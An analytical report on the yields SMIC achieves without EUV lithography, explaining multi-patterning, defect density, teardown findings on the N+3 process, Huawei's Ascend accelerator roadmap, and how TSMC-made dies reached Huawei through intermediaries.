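# SMIC's Chip Yields Without EUV and Huawei's Ascend Output

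## Yield, SMIC's processes and the Ascend accelerators

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's leading contract chipmaker, manufacturing chips that other companies design. Its best-known customer is Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms and electronics group, which sells Ascend AI accelerators as a Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. SMIC has made chips of the class the industry labels 7 nanometres since about 2022, and somewhat denser ones since 2025, without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that foreign chipmakers use for their densest products. Neither company publishes the yield, meaning the share of these chips that work, and outsiders do not know it. Yield determines how many accelerators Huawei gets from a given number of silicon wafers and what each one costs.

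HiSilicon is the arm of Huawei that designs the Ascend accelerators and the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, used to manufacture both. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC's best machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

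### The controls behind the situation

Before the American controls, Huawei was among TSMC's largest customers and the only one using its first EUV process, according to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. That ended in late 2020, after the United States barred chipmakers that use American technology from producing Huawei's designs without a licence. SMIC was the obvious substitute, but the Dutch government has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of tools for making advanced ones. Nvidia kept selling slightly weakened versions until an update a year later restricted those too, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.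 In December 2024 another rule cut off high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines build transistors and wiring on it in layers. For each layer, they lay down a film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. When the lines are too fine for one exposure, SMIC repeats this cycle several times for a single layer. This is called multi-patterning, and it creates more chances for errors in each layer. The finished wafer is covered with copies of the same rectangular circuit, each called a die. Probes test every die electrically,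 a saw cuts the wafer up, and the manufacturer keeps the dies that pass.

Die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to be used. Designers of large chips build in spare circuits, and CSIS describes how Nvidia blows electrical fuses on a die so that a defect switches off a redundant part or lowers performance instead of ruining the die. A company that sells these lower-performance chips gets a higher die yield from the same wafer than one that accepts only perfect dies. Two yield estimates can therefore differ even if both assume silicon of the same quality.

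To make an accelerator, good logic dies, which do the calculating, must be packaged close to memory, which in most AI accelerators is HBM. Logic and memory sit together on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, because its thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board could. Packaging yield is the share of assembled accelerators that work. It is separate from die yield, and a failure at this stage is more expensive because it can ruin good logic dies and good memory.

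Suppose a factory produces 1,000 dies at a die yield of 40%. The 400 good dies are enough for 200 accelerators with two dies each, and at a packaging yield of 90%, 180 of those work. The die yield is applied only once because the packager discards bad dies before pairing the rest. News reports often give "the yield" of an Ascend chip without specifying whether it is the die yield or the packaging yield, and "chip" can refer to a die or to the finished accelerator. Counting the 400 good dies as 400 accelerators would more than double the estimate of Huawei's output.

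### Defect density, and why large dies suffer most

Stray particles, flaws in a film and misprinted lines can all kill a die. Engineers sum them up as the defect density, written D0: the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random, a die of area A catches A × D0 of them on average. The chance that it catches none follows from the Poisson distribution, the standard mathematics of rare independent events:

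Y = exp(−A × D0)

Y is the die yield and exp is the exponential function. Die area is in the exponent, so doubling the area squares the yield, for example from 50% to 25%.

Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor covers about 1.4 square centimetres, and each logic die in the Ascend 910C accelerator covers about 6.65. With a D0 of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the formula gives a yield of 76% for the phone processor and 26% for the Ascend die. Halving D0 to 0.1 raises the phone processor's yield to 87% and the Ascend die's to 51%, which gives the factory almost twice as many good Ascend dies from every wafer. A phone on sale with an SMIC processor is therefore fairly weak evidence that SMIC can make large AI dies economically.

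The formula is a first approximation. Real defects tend to cluster on a few dies and leave more of the others clean, so large dies yield better than the average defect density would suggest. Spare circuits raise their yield further. But the formula also leaves out losses unrelated to random defects, such as a layer printed out of line across much of the wafer or transistors that switch too slowly to meet the specification. These losses can be large on a young process.

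### SMIC's advanced processes

SMIC names its advanced processes by counting up from its older 14-nanometre generation. The first product that outsiders identified on each was small, a bitcoin-mining chip on the first process and a phone processor on each of the next two.

| Process | First known product | Date | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | Bitcoin-mining chip | Mid-2022 | 7nm-class |
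| N+2 | Kirin 9000s phone processor | Late 2023 | 7nm-class |
| N+3 | Kirin 9030 phone processor | Late 2025 | 7nm-, 6nm- or 5nm-class, depending on the analyst |

The labels in the last column no longer correspond to any length on the chip, so analysts can disagree about how to classify the same process. Ahmad and Wagner, who cut open a Kirin 9030, call N+3 a third-generation 7nm process and say its density matches that of TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7nm process. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin accelerators, and describes it as equivalent to a process between 5nm and 7nm.

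Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3's standard cells, the small repeated blocks from which designers assemble logic, are 228 nanometres high, 9.5% shorter than the 252-nanometre cells on N+2. The spacing between transistor gates also shrank by 9.5%, so a comparable cell takes up about 18% less area. The improvement is real, but small compared with the gap between SMIC and TSMC.

### The Ascend accelerators

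Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, when it could still use TSMC and EUV. Later models with the 910 name were manufactured differently.

| Accelerator | Logic dies | Approximate area of each | Memory | Maker of the logic dies | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 1 | 456 mm² | 32 GB HBM | TSMC | 2019 |
| 910B | 1 | 665 mm² | 64 GB HBM | TSMC and SMIC | By 2023 |
| 910C | 2 | 665 mm² | 128 GB HBM | TSMC and SMIC | In volume in 2025 |
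| 950PR | 2 | 400 mm² | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | SMIC (N+3) | First quarter of 2026 |
| 950DT | 2 | 400 mm² | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | SMIC (N+3) | Autumn 2026 |
| 960 | Not published | Not published | 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s (960DT) | SMIC (N+3) | Due in 2027 |

The die areas for the 910C and the 950 models come from Epoch AI, which also assigns the 950 and 960 to N+3. The 910C is essentially two 910B dies in one package. Many of the dies in the 910B and 910C came from TSMC through intermediaries, despite export controls. Huawei moved to smaller dies with the 950, probably to improve yield.

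The two 950 models contain the same logic die but differ in memory, as the Huawei executive Eric Xu explained in his 2025 keynote on the company's roadmap, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. The 950PR is for "prefill", the stage at which an AI model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT is for training models and for "decode", the stage at which a model writes its answer and repeatedly fetches its parameters from memory. Xu described the memory in both as HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. It thinks they are closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. If so, Huawei can build the 950PR without HBM, its scarcest component, while every 950DT needs some. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship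 in 2026 to carry 96 GB each instead of the full 144 GB.

Xu's roadmap scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, and Huawei has roughly kept to it. A liquid-cooled cluster with room for 1,024 950DTs started up in Shanghai in September, and another, for foreign customers, started in the southern port of Shantou in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post. Huawei's cloud business opened its Ascend 950 service to customers in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

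None of this establishes production volume, but supply looks tight. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were short. The AI company DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs.

The 960 is not yet on sale. Xu scheduled it for the fourth quarter of 2027, but in September 2026 Huawei brought it forward, with a 960DT planned for the first quarter of 2027 and a 960PR for the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The planned memory bandwidth has also increased. Xu promised twice that of the 950, which would be 8 terabytes per second for the DT model, and ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале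 2027* (2026) gives 9.6.

At the same September event, Huawei announced that it had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes", groups of cabinets wired to work as a single machine. Sources disagree on which chip these supernodes use, and choosing the wrong one could badly distort a count of accelerators. TechNode reports that they use the 910C, but 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says they use the 950. TechNode's version is much more plausible. A 910C supernode holds up to 384 accelerators, and Xu had already counted more than 300 such systems a year earlier. The 950 supernode that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 held 1,024. A thousand of those would have required about a million 950s by September, nearly as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

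### Why the yields are secret and why outsiders want them

Chipmakers keep their yields secret because a customer who knows the yield can work out the manufacturer's costs and bargain accordingly. SMIC and Huawei have another reason, which is that a published figure would help American officials see which of their controls are working. Huawei's public and private remarks do not settle the matter either, because they vary with the audience. CSIS reports that the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about domestic chip production. Seven months later, Xu repeated to customers that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time. These statements can both be true, and neither gives a yield figure.

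SMIC's yield bears directly on US policy. CSIS argues that the United States can keep its lead in AI only if it both prevents large-scale chip smuggling and stops Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. A die yield of 20% would suggest that the alternative is expensive and hard to expand, while 60% would suggest that export controls have delayed Huawei and SMIC less than supporters hoped. Yield also matters to investors and Chinese AI companies because it affects how many accelerators will be available and at what price.

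How much SMIC's yield affects the number of accelerators Huawei can make is disputed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with less than 4% of the total computing power that Nvidia will ship, and identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the component limiting Huawei's production. If that is right, a higher die yield at SMIC would make each accelerator cheaper this year but add few to the total, because there would be no memory for the extra dies.

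## How SMIC prints fine layers without EUV, and where yield is lost

### The limit of a single exposure

A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its lenses project a reduced image of the pattern onto the wafer. Light blurs at small scales, which limits how fine the image can be. ASML gives the limit as a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

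CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, so the smallest feature they can print with 193-nanometre light is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

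Chip engineers usually talk about pitch, the width of one line plus the gap beside it. Lines and gaps of 36 nm give a pitch of about 72 nm, but the pitches factories achieve are slightly larger. Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up*, written as 7nm production was starting, puts the practical limit at 80 nm. TSMC reached 76 nm on its 7nm process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*.

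The finest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor have a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half of that. EUV scanners can print such lines directly. The Belgian research institute imec did it at a pitch of 32 nm in 2017, according to its *EUV lithography*. SMIC has to make such fine lines from coarser patterns.

### Double and quadruple patterning

One way to do this is to print every second line, etch it, and then print the remaining lines in the gaps. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. Its weakness is that the second pattern must land exactly midway between the lines of the first. If it lands 3 nm too far to the left, the gaps are alternately 3 nm too narrow and 3 nm too wide. Overlay is how accurately one pattern lines up with those before it.

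Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) gets around the problem by printing only one set of lines and growing the rest from their edges. Abercrombie (2015), in *Self-Aligned Double Patterning, Part One*, describes a common version for copper wiring:

1. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and an etching machine transfers them into a hard film. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
2. A deposition machine coats the wafer with a thin film, which also covers the side walls of the mandrels.
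3. An etch removes this film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the side walls. The strips that remain are the spacers, two for every mandrel.
4. Another etch removes the mandrels, and the spacers stay standing on their own.
5. The scanner prints a second pattern, the block mask, which covers every area where the circuit needs no wire.
6. A final etch digs trenches wherever neither a spacer nor the block mask protects the surface. Copper fills the trenches and becomes the wiring.

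Each mandrel has two sides, so the spacers are twice as dense as the lines the scanner printed. Their position depends on the thickness of a film, which deposition machines control very well, rather than on the alignment of two exposures. But the masks look little like the circuit they produce, because designers have to lengthen some shapes and add others that are not in the circuit so that spacers form where they are needed.

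Halving a 76 nm pitch gives 38 nm, which is about as far as SADP can go with DUV light. A 32.5 nm pitch would need mandrels with a pitch of 65 nm, below the physical limit of 72 nm. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) reaches this pitch by repeating the spacer steps. The first spacers serve as mandrels for a second coating, a second etch leaves new spacers on their sides, and the chipmaker then removes the first set, leaving four lines for every one printed. The scanner can easily print the 130 nm pitch needed for a final pitch of 32.5 nm, but the deposition and etching that follow are hard.

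SAQP also produces only long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop, so further masks must cut the lines or block parts of them. One SAQP layer can require up to four such masks in addition to the mandrel mask, according to *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred's commentary on a patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024. Lines that come from the first spacers and lines that come from the gaps between the second spacers lie under different materials, so a single etch cannot cut both. SMIC's application proposes using the same masks to pattern other zones of the chip by LELE, which would give designers more freedom there without adding masks. The application suggests that SMIC is trying to limit the number of masks, but it does not establish that the company uses this scheme in production.

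### What can go wrong in the extra steps

The cut masks reintroduce overlay errors. SADP and SAQP align the lines with one another, but the scanner still has to place each cut on the right line and each via, a vertical connection between layers, on the right wire. A cut that lands a few nanometres off can nick the neighbouring wire or leave two wires connected.

Engineers add up such deviations as edge placement error, the distance between where the edge of a feature should be and where it is. Semiconductor Engineering gives a rule of thumb that the total must stay within about a quarter of the pitch, which is 10 nm for a 40 nm pitch and about 8 nm for a 32.5 nm pitch. Scanners are much more accurate than this. The overlay error of ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm on the NXT:2000i, the technology journalist Raaijmakers reports. But the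 scanner's error is only part of the total, and each additional mask adds more. ASML can also do little to improve the machines SMIC already has, because export rules forbid it to raise the overlay accuracy of scanners installed in China by more than 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

Uneven spacing, called pitch walking, is a particular problem of SAQP. Of the four gaps produced from one printed pattern, two are normally equal, and the others can each drift separately. According to *SAQP pitch walk metrology using single target metrology*, the gaps depend on the original exposure, two rounds of mandrel and spacer etching, and two spacer depositions. If the first spacer is slightly too thick, some gaps widen and others shrink, and the pattern repeats across the die. This also disturbs later steps, because wide and narrow openings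 etch at different rates. For pitches of 18 to 24 nm, finer than anything SMIC is known to make, imec specified that line widths should vary by no more than 0.5 nm and that edge roughness should stay below 1 nm, according to Semiconductor Digest. Roughness matters because a wire can break where both its edges curve inwards, or touch its neighbour where they bulge.

Every deposition, etch and cleaning step can also drop a particle on the wafer. A 7nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware. As an illustration, if each step ruined 1% of the dies that were still good, 91% would survive nine steps and 71% would survive 34. If each step ruined only 0.1%, the figures would be 99% and 97%, so extra steps reduce yield less in a factory where each step is very clean.

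The extra masks and measurements also reduce the number of wafers each scanner finishes and make each wafer take longer to complete, as SEMI's *Changes and Challenges Abound in Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains. The longer production time slows yield improvement, though it doesn't damage dies directly. An engineer who changes an etch recipe has to wait for wafers to finish the remaining steps before learning from electrical tests whether the change helped.

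### Why wiring fails abruptly

A chipmaker builds the transistors first (the front end), then the metal wiring on top of them (the back end). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* argues that transistor performance declines gradually as errors grow, while the yield of the metal layers can collapse once errors exceed what the design allows.

A transistor with a slightly misshapen channel usually still switches. It may leak current or switch slowly, but the manufacturer can often lower the clock speed or sell the chip as a cheaper model. Wiring defects are harder to work around, because whether two wires touch or a via reaches its wire is not a matter of degree.

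Yield can drop suddenly as placement errors grow because each die has so many wires. Suppose a die has a billion places where an edge more than 8 nm out of position causes a short circuit or a break, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If 8 nm is seven standard deviations, fewer than one die in 300 has a failure. If the typical error grows by a sixth, so that 8 nm is only six standard deviations, the average die has two failures and about 14% of dies have none. Real errors are not independent, since a misaligned exposure shifts everything it prints in the same direction, but this also tends to cause sudden losses because whole groups of dies fail together.

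Transistors can also fail outright, and a chip that is too slow for any product is as useless as one with a broken wire. Ahmad and Wagner found that the middle and small processor cores in the Kirin 9030 could not hold their rated maximum frequencies, which may reflect heat, power or unstable circuits. Huawei still sold the processor, which it could not have done if the power supply had a short circuit.

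### What the teardowns of N+3 found

SMIC publishes no dimensions for its advanced processes, so outsiders buy Huawei phones and measure the chips. TechInsights, a teardown firm, identified the earlier N+2 process this way in September 2023. It found that the Kirin 9000s die measured 107 square millimetres and carried marks that pointed to SMIC. It concluded that the process was 7nm-class based on the spacing of the gates, the lowest wires and the fins (the thin vertical ridges that form the transistors' channels).

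In December 2025 the firm did the same for the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes the process as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm technology that remains well short of the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers, but Ahmad and Wagner published many of their own in June 2026, so their report is the best public source on N+3.

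They used transmission electron microscopy, which sends a beam of electrons through an extremely thin slice of the chip. They cut slices in two perpendicular directions because each direction exposes only some of the wiring layers. The images covered areas as small as 321 nm across. For comparison, they did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6, a process that uses EUV for some layers.

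The table gives the main dimensions in nanometres. M0 is the lowest wiring layer, which connects transistors inside a standard cell, and M1 to M3 are the layers above it. Most of the N+2 figures follow from the percentage reductions that Ahmad and Wagner report.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Standard cell height | 252 | 228 | 240 |
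| M0 pitch | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 pitch | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 pitch | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| M3 pitch | 44 | 44 | 40 |

N+3 has a calculated density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. These are theoretical figures for a standard mix of two kinds of logic cell, and a real chip also contains many other components.

All the N+2 wiring in the table is loose enough for SADP. On N+3, only M0 is too tight for SADP, and its shape fits SAQP. Ahmad and Wagner measured M0 wires that alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, the kind of unevenness that two rounds of spacers leave. Roughly 10 nm of insulator separates neighboring wires. The M0 trenches also narrow towards the bottom more than those of M1 and M2. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench without voids, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the tight pitch.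 M1 and M2, at pitches of 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with SADP but at the limit of what it can do.

SMIC's method for making the fins was harder to work out. In the processor cores, fins about 32 nm apart alternate with wider gaps of 78 and 88 nm, a pattern that more than one sequence of steps could have produced. Ahmad and Wagner then examined a block of on-chip memory with a more complicated arrangement of fins. A single set of mandrels 128 nm apart, with SAQP dividing that spacing by four to 32 nm, accounts for both patterns.

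Besides printing finer lines, SMIC increases density by placing the electrical contact of each gate directly above the active part of the transistor instead of off to one side, which makes the cell shorter. TSMC does not do this on N6. It is a sensible trade-off for a company without EUV, but the contact must be placed precisely to avoid touching its neighbours.

TechInsights has since reconstructed the order of manufacturing steps and the complete set of masks, layer by layer, in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. A mask set is more useful than a list of dimensions for understanding yield because it shows how many times SMIC has to align a new pattern with the old ones. The firm's equivalent report for N+2, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, lists hundreds of process steps.

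A teardown can show who made a chip, how large its features are and roughly which steps produced them. It can also measure the transistors' electrical behavior, as TechInsights did for N+2 in *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double from quadruple patterning, but not which wavelength of light printed a layer. The conclusion that SMIC used only DUV is a very safe inference, because nobody has sold China an EUV machine.

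Teardowns can't measure die yield, because every chip in a phone has already passed SMIC's tests. TechInsights found in late 2024 that the Kirin 9020 had the same critical dimensions as the Kirin 9000s of a year earlier, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process*. SMIC's yield could have doubled in that year without changing those measurements. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy wrote that N+3 was "expected to face significant yield challenges", but he inferred this from the tight metal pitch, not from a count of bad dies. The yield percentages quoted for N+3 come from sources other than teardowns.

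### Whether N+3 is a 5nm-class process

Before the teardowns, observers guessed that the Kirin 9030 was made on a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. The measurements have narrowed the disagreement but not fully resolved it, because the dimensions do not all match the same process.

The best case for calling N+3 a "5nm" process is its M0 pitch of 32.5 nm, close to the 30 nm minimum metal pitch that WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging* estimated in 2019 for TSMC's 5nm process, N5. But N+3's gate pitch is 57 nm, the same as that of TSMC's 7nm process and far looser than the 48 nm the article estimated for N5. N+3's transistor density falls between the two generations. It is about 82% of N5's if N5 has roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre, as Ahmad and Wagner estimate, or 66% using WikiChip's older estimate of 171 million.

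Most who have examined the evidence, including Ahmad and Wagner, label the process 7nm. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, calls it 7nm-class, while Tom's Hardware places it between 7nm and 5nm. Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm, down from 63 nm in N+2. This contradicts Tom's Hardware's interpretation of TechInsights' first findings, which was that transistor spacing had hardly changed since N+2.

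TechInsights classified N+1 by the height and width of its standard cells, even though several other dimensions were looser than its competitors', as Clarke reported in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*. By the same test, N+3 belongs with N6, because its cells are 5% shorter than N6's and its gate pitch is identical. Classifying a process by its smallest dimension alone gives misleading results. N+3's M0 pitch is tighter than the 36 nm Intel uses in its newest laptop processors, but Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that Intel's process is denser and more efficient.

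The label matters for yield mainly because it leads people to compare the process with TSMC's N5. TSMC uses EUV extensively to make N5, so N5 yields are a poor guide to those of a DUV process with a similar name. TSMC's original 7nm process is a better comparison.

### TSMC and Intel also tried this without EUV

TSMC began mass production of that process, N7, in April 2018, using only DUV. WikiChip's table of N7 design rules lists SAQP for the fins, at a pitch of 30 nm, and SADP for the gates and the five lowest wiring layers. TSMC could have made the wire pitch smaller, but stopped at 40 nm to avoid quadruple patterning for metal.

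TSMC's N7 process, which used DUV, yielded very well. TSMC reported 0.09 defects per square centimetre only three quarters after volume production began (Cutress, 2020, *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*). Under the simple Poisson formula, that implies a yield of 88% for a die the size of the Kirin 9030 and 55% for one the size of the Ascend 910C's logic dies, not counting any defective dies made usable by spare circuits. DUV alone therefore does not explain a low yield on a 7nm-class process.

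TSMC's later processes support the same conclusion. N6 uses the same design rules as N7 but replaces some DUV steps with EUV, and TSMC describes N6's defect density as similar to N7's. EUV shortened the process without noticeably reducing defects. It seems to have helped more on N5, where the lines are finer. Cutress reports that N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same age, and suggests that replacing four DUV steps with one EUV step is part of the reason. AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reports that TSMC gives much the same explanation. These are TSMC's statements about its own products, but customers buying the wafers would soon notice if they were badly wrong.

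Intel, by contrast, had poor yields on its own DUV-only process, which it called 10nm but was about as dense as TSMC's N7. It planned to ship processors made on it in the second half of 2016, but in April 2018 it postponed volume production to 2019 because of the yields, as Shilov reported in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed the very high density and the multi-patterning it required, which took five or six exposures for some features.

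Both companies had better access to equipment than SMIC has now, and neither used EUV, so the gap between them must come from how they designed and ran their processes. TSMC spaced its wires widely enough to print them with SADP. It had also used an earlier 10nm process largely to learn how to remove defects. In 2019 it told reporters that N7's defect density had fallen faster than that of any earlier process.

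N+2 looks like N7 in this respect, with wires spaced no more tightly than TSMC's. If N+2 yields much worse, the likely causes are SMIC's equipment, experience and control of each step, all of which can improve with time. N+3 is riskier because it relies on quadruple patterning for metal, which TSMC avoided on N7. Even so, its yields need not stay low. Intel eventually got its 10nm process into volume production without EUV, about three years later than planned.

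## The TSMC-made dies inside the Ascend 910B and 910C

By one estimate, Huawei shipped 1.3 million Ascend 910B and 910C accelerators in 2024 and 2025. TSMC made many of their dies, perhaps nearly all. Huawei obtained these dies through intermediaries and stockpiled them before the supply ended in late 2024. Its sales are therefore weak evidence of how well SMIC makes large dies like these.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei after 2020

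A contract chipmaker often does not know what product its chips will go into, and TSMC has stressed this in its defence. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC says its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final use of its chips. It adds in its report for 2025 that export controls often depend on performance characteristics that a manufacturer may be unable to verify.

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. But it later made a chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, that matched the one in Huawei's 910B, according to *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (Freifeld, 2025), a Reuters story that cites two people familiar with the American investigation. TSMC's statement can still be true, because its customer was Sophgo. TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025), an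 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

Sophgo denied in October 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei, and how the dies got from one company to the other remains unclear. There may also have been other intermediaries, since CSIS writes of "shell companies" in the plural. GuruFocus' *TSMC Chips Found in Huawei AI Gear* lists PowerAir Pte and Sophgo among 16 companies that Washington blacklisted over allegations that they helped Huawei get restricted chips, but that is weak evidence that PowerAir was a second source of Ascend dies.

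The orders may have broken two American rules: the 2020 ban on using American technology to make chips for Huawei, and the requirement for a licence to use that technology to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC should not have made this chip for a company headquartered in China, because the design was for AI and could easily end up with a firm like Huawei. If Heim is right, TSMC could have refused the orders without knowing Huawei was involved, which weakens its argument about limited visibility.

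### The 910B teardown and the US investigation

The affair became public in October 2024, when the news site The Information reported that the US Department of Commerce was investigating whether TSMC had made phone or AI chips for Huawei. TSMC responded on 18 October that it was a law-abiding company and would act promptly on any sign of a problem (Taipei Times, 2024).

Within days, on 22 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. The report cited people familiar with the unpublished teardown. TSMC suspended its shipments to Sophgo. The same month, it notified the American and Taiwanese authorities that one type of customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity" or built into such an entity's product.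 According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

Bloomberg interpreted the discovery as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips. That is plausible, but Huawei had reason to buy from TSMC even if SMIC's yield was respectable. Each TSMC die freed space on an SMIC wafer that Huawei could use for phone processors.

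Washington then closed the route in stages. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping 7nm or more advanced chips to China if they could be used for AI. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei and issued the Foundry Rule, which limits advanced chip production to approved customers. CSIS expected the rule to end Huawei's access to TSMC for AI chips, but warned that an approved design company might be tempted to act as a front.

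It is less certain that Huawei lost access to TSMC for other products. In the September 2025 SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues said they believed Huawei was still getting networking chips from TSMC through shell companies, and had also had its data-centre processor made there. These are not Ascend dies, but if they are right, the arrangement helps Ascend production by leaving more of SMIC's capacity free.

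In April 2025 Freifeld's sources said TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a penalty of that size would require at least $500 million of chip sales. Settlements can be far below the maximum. In 2023 the hard-disk maker Seagate paid $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion of disks to Huawei.

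No public report of a fine on TSMC had appeared by early December 2026. When Freifeld wrote, the Commerce Department had taken no public action. The department normally begins by sending the company a proposed charging letter that lists the dates and value of the alleged violations, and the company has 30 days to respond. TSMC's annual report for 2025, which mentions events as late as March 2026, says the company was still cooperating with requests for information and mentions no penalty in the matter. In the summer of 2026, a US House member was still asking the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers vet their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

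### How many dies TSMC made

Neither TSMC nor Huawei has published a count of these dies. In March 2025 CSIS reported that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B logic dies and Huawei now had all of them. A month later Heim told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching the Sophgo design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. In September Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, and McGuire also puts it at nearly 3 million.

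These figures are consistent, since "more than 2 million" is only a minimum. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth because they are more specific and came later. But they are so similar that they may all come from the same estimate, in which case their agreement would add little to their reliability. It is also unclear whether the counts include dies that failed TSMC's electrical tests.

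TSMC could have filled orders on this scale without using much of its capacity. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of these dies. If 55% of them worked, as the Poisson formula implies for TSMC's 7nm process, 2.9 million good dies would require about 66,000 wafers, or fewer than 3,000 a month over two years. CSIS reports that SMIC makes 20,000 7nm wafers a month with a die yield of roughly 20%. At that rate, SMIC would have needed its entire 7nm output for about nine months to make the same number of good dies.

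### The 910C teardown

The 2024 teardown did not establish what was inside the newer 910C, which went into volume production after TSMC had stopped deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed the CSIS account on this point. According to the article, TSMC had made only the die of the original 910 from 2019, SMIC made the 910B on N+1 and the 910C on N+2, and the 910C contained one logic die rather than two.

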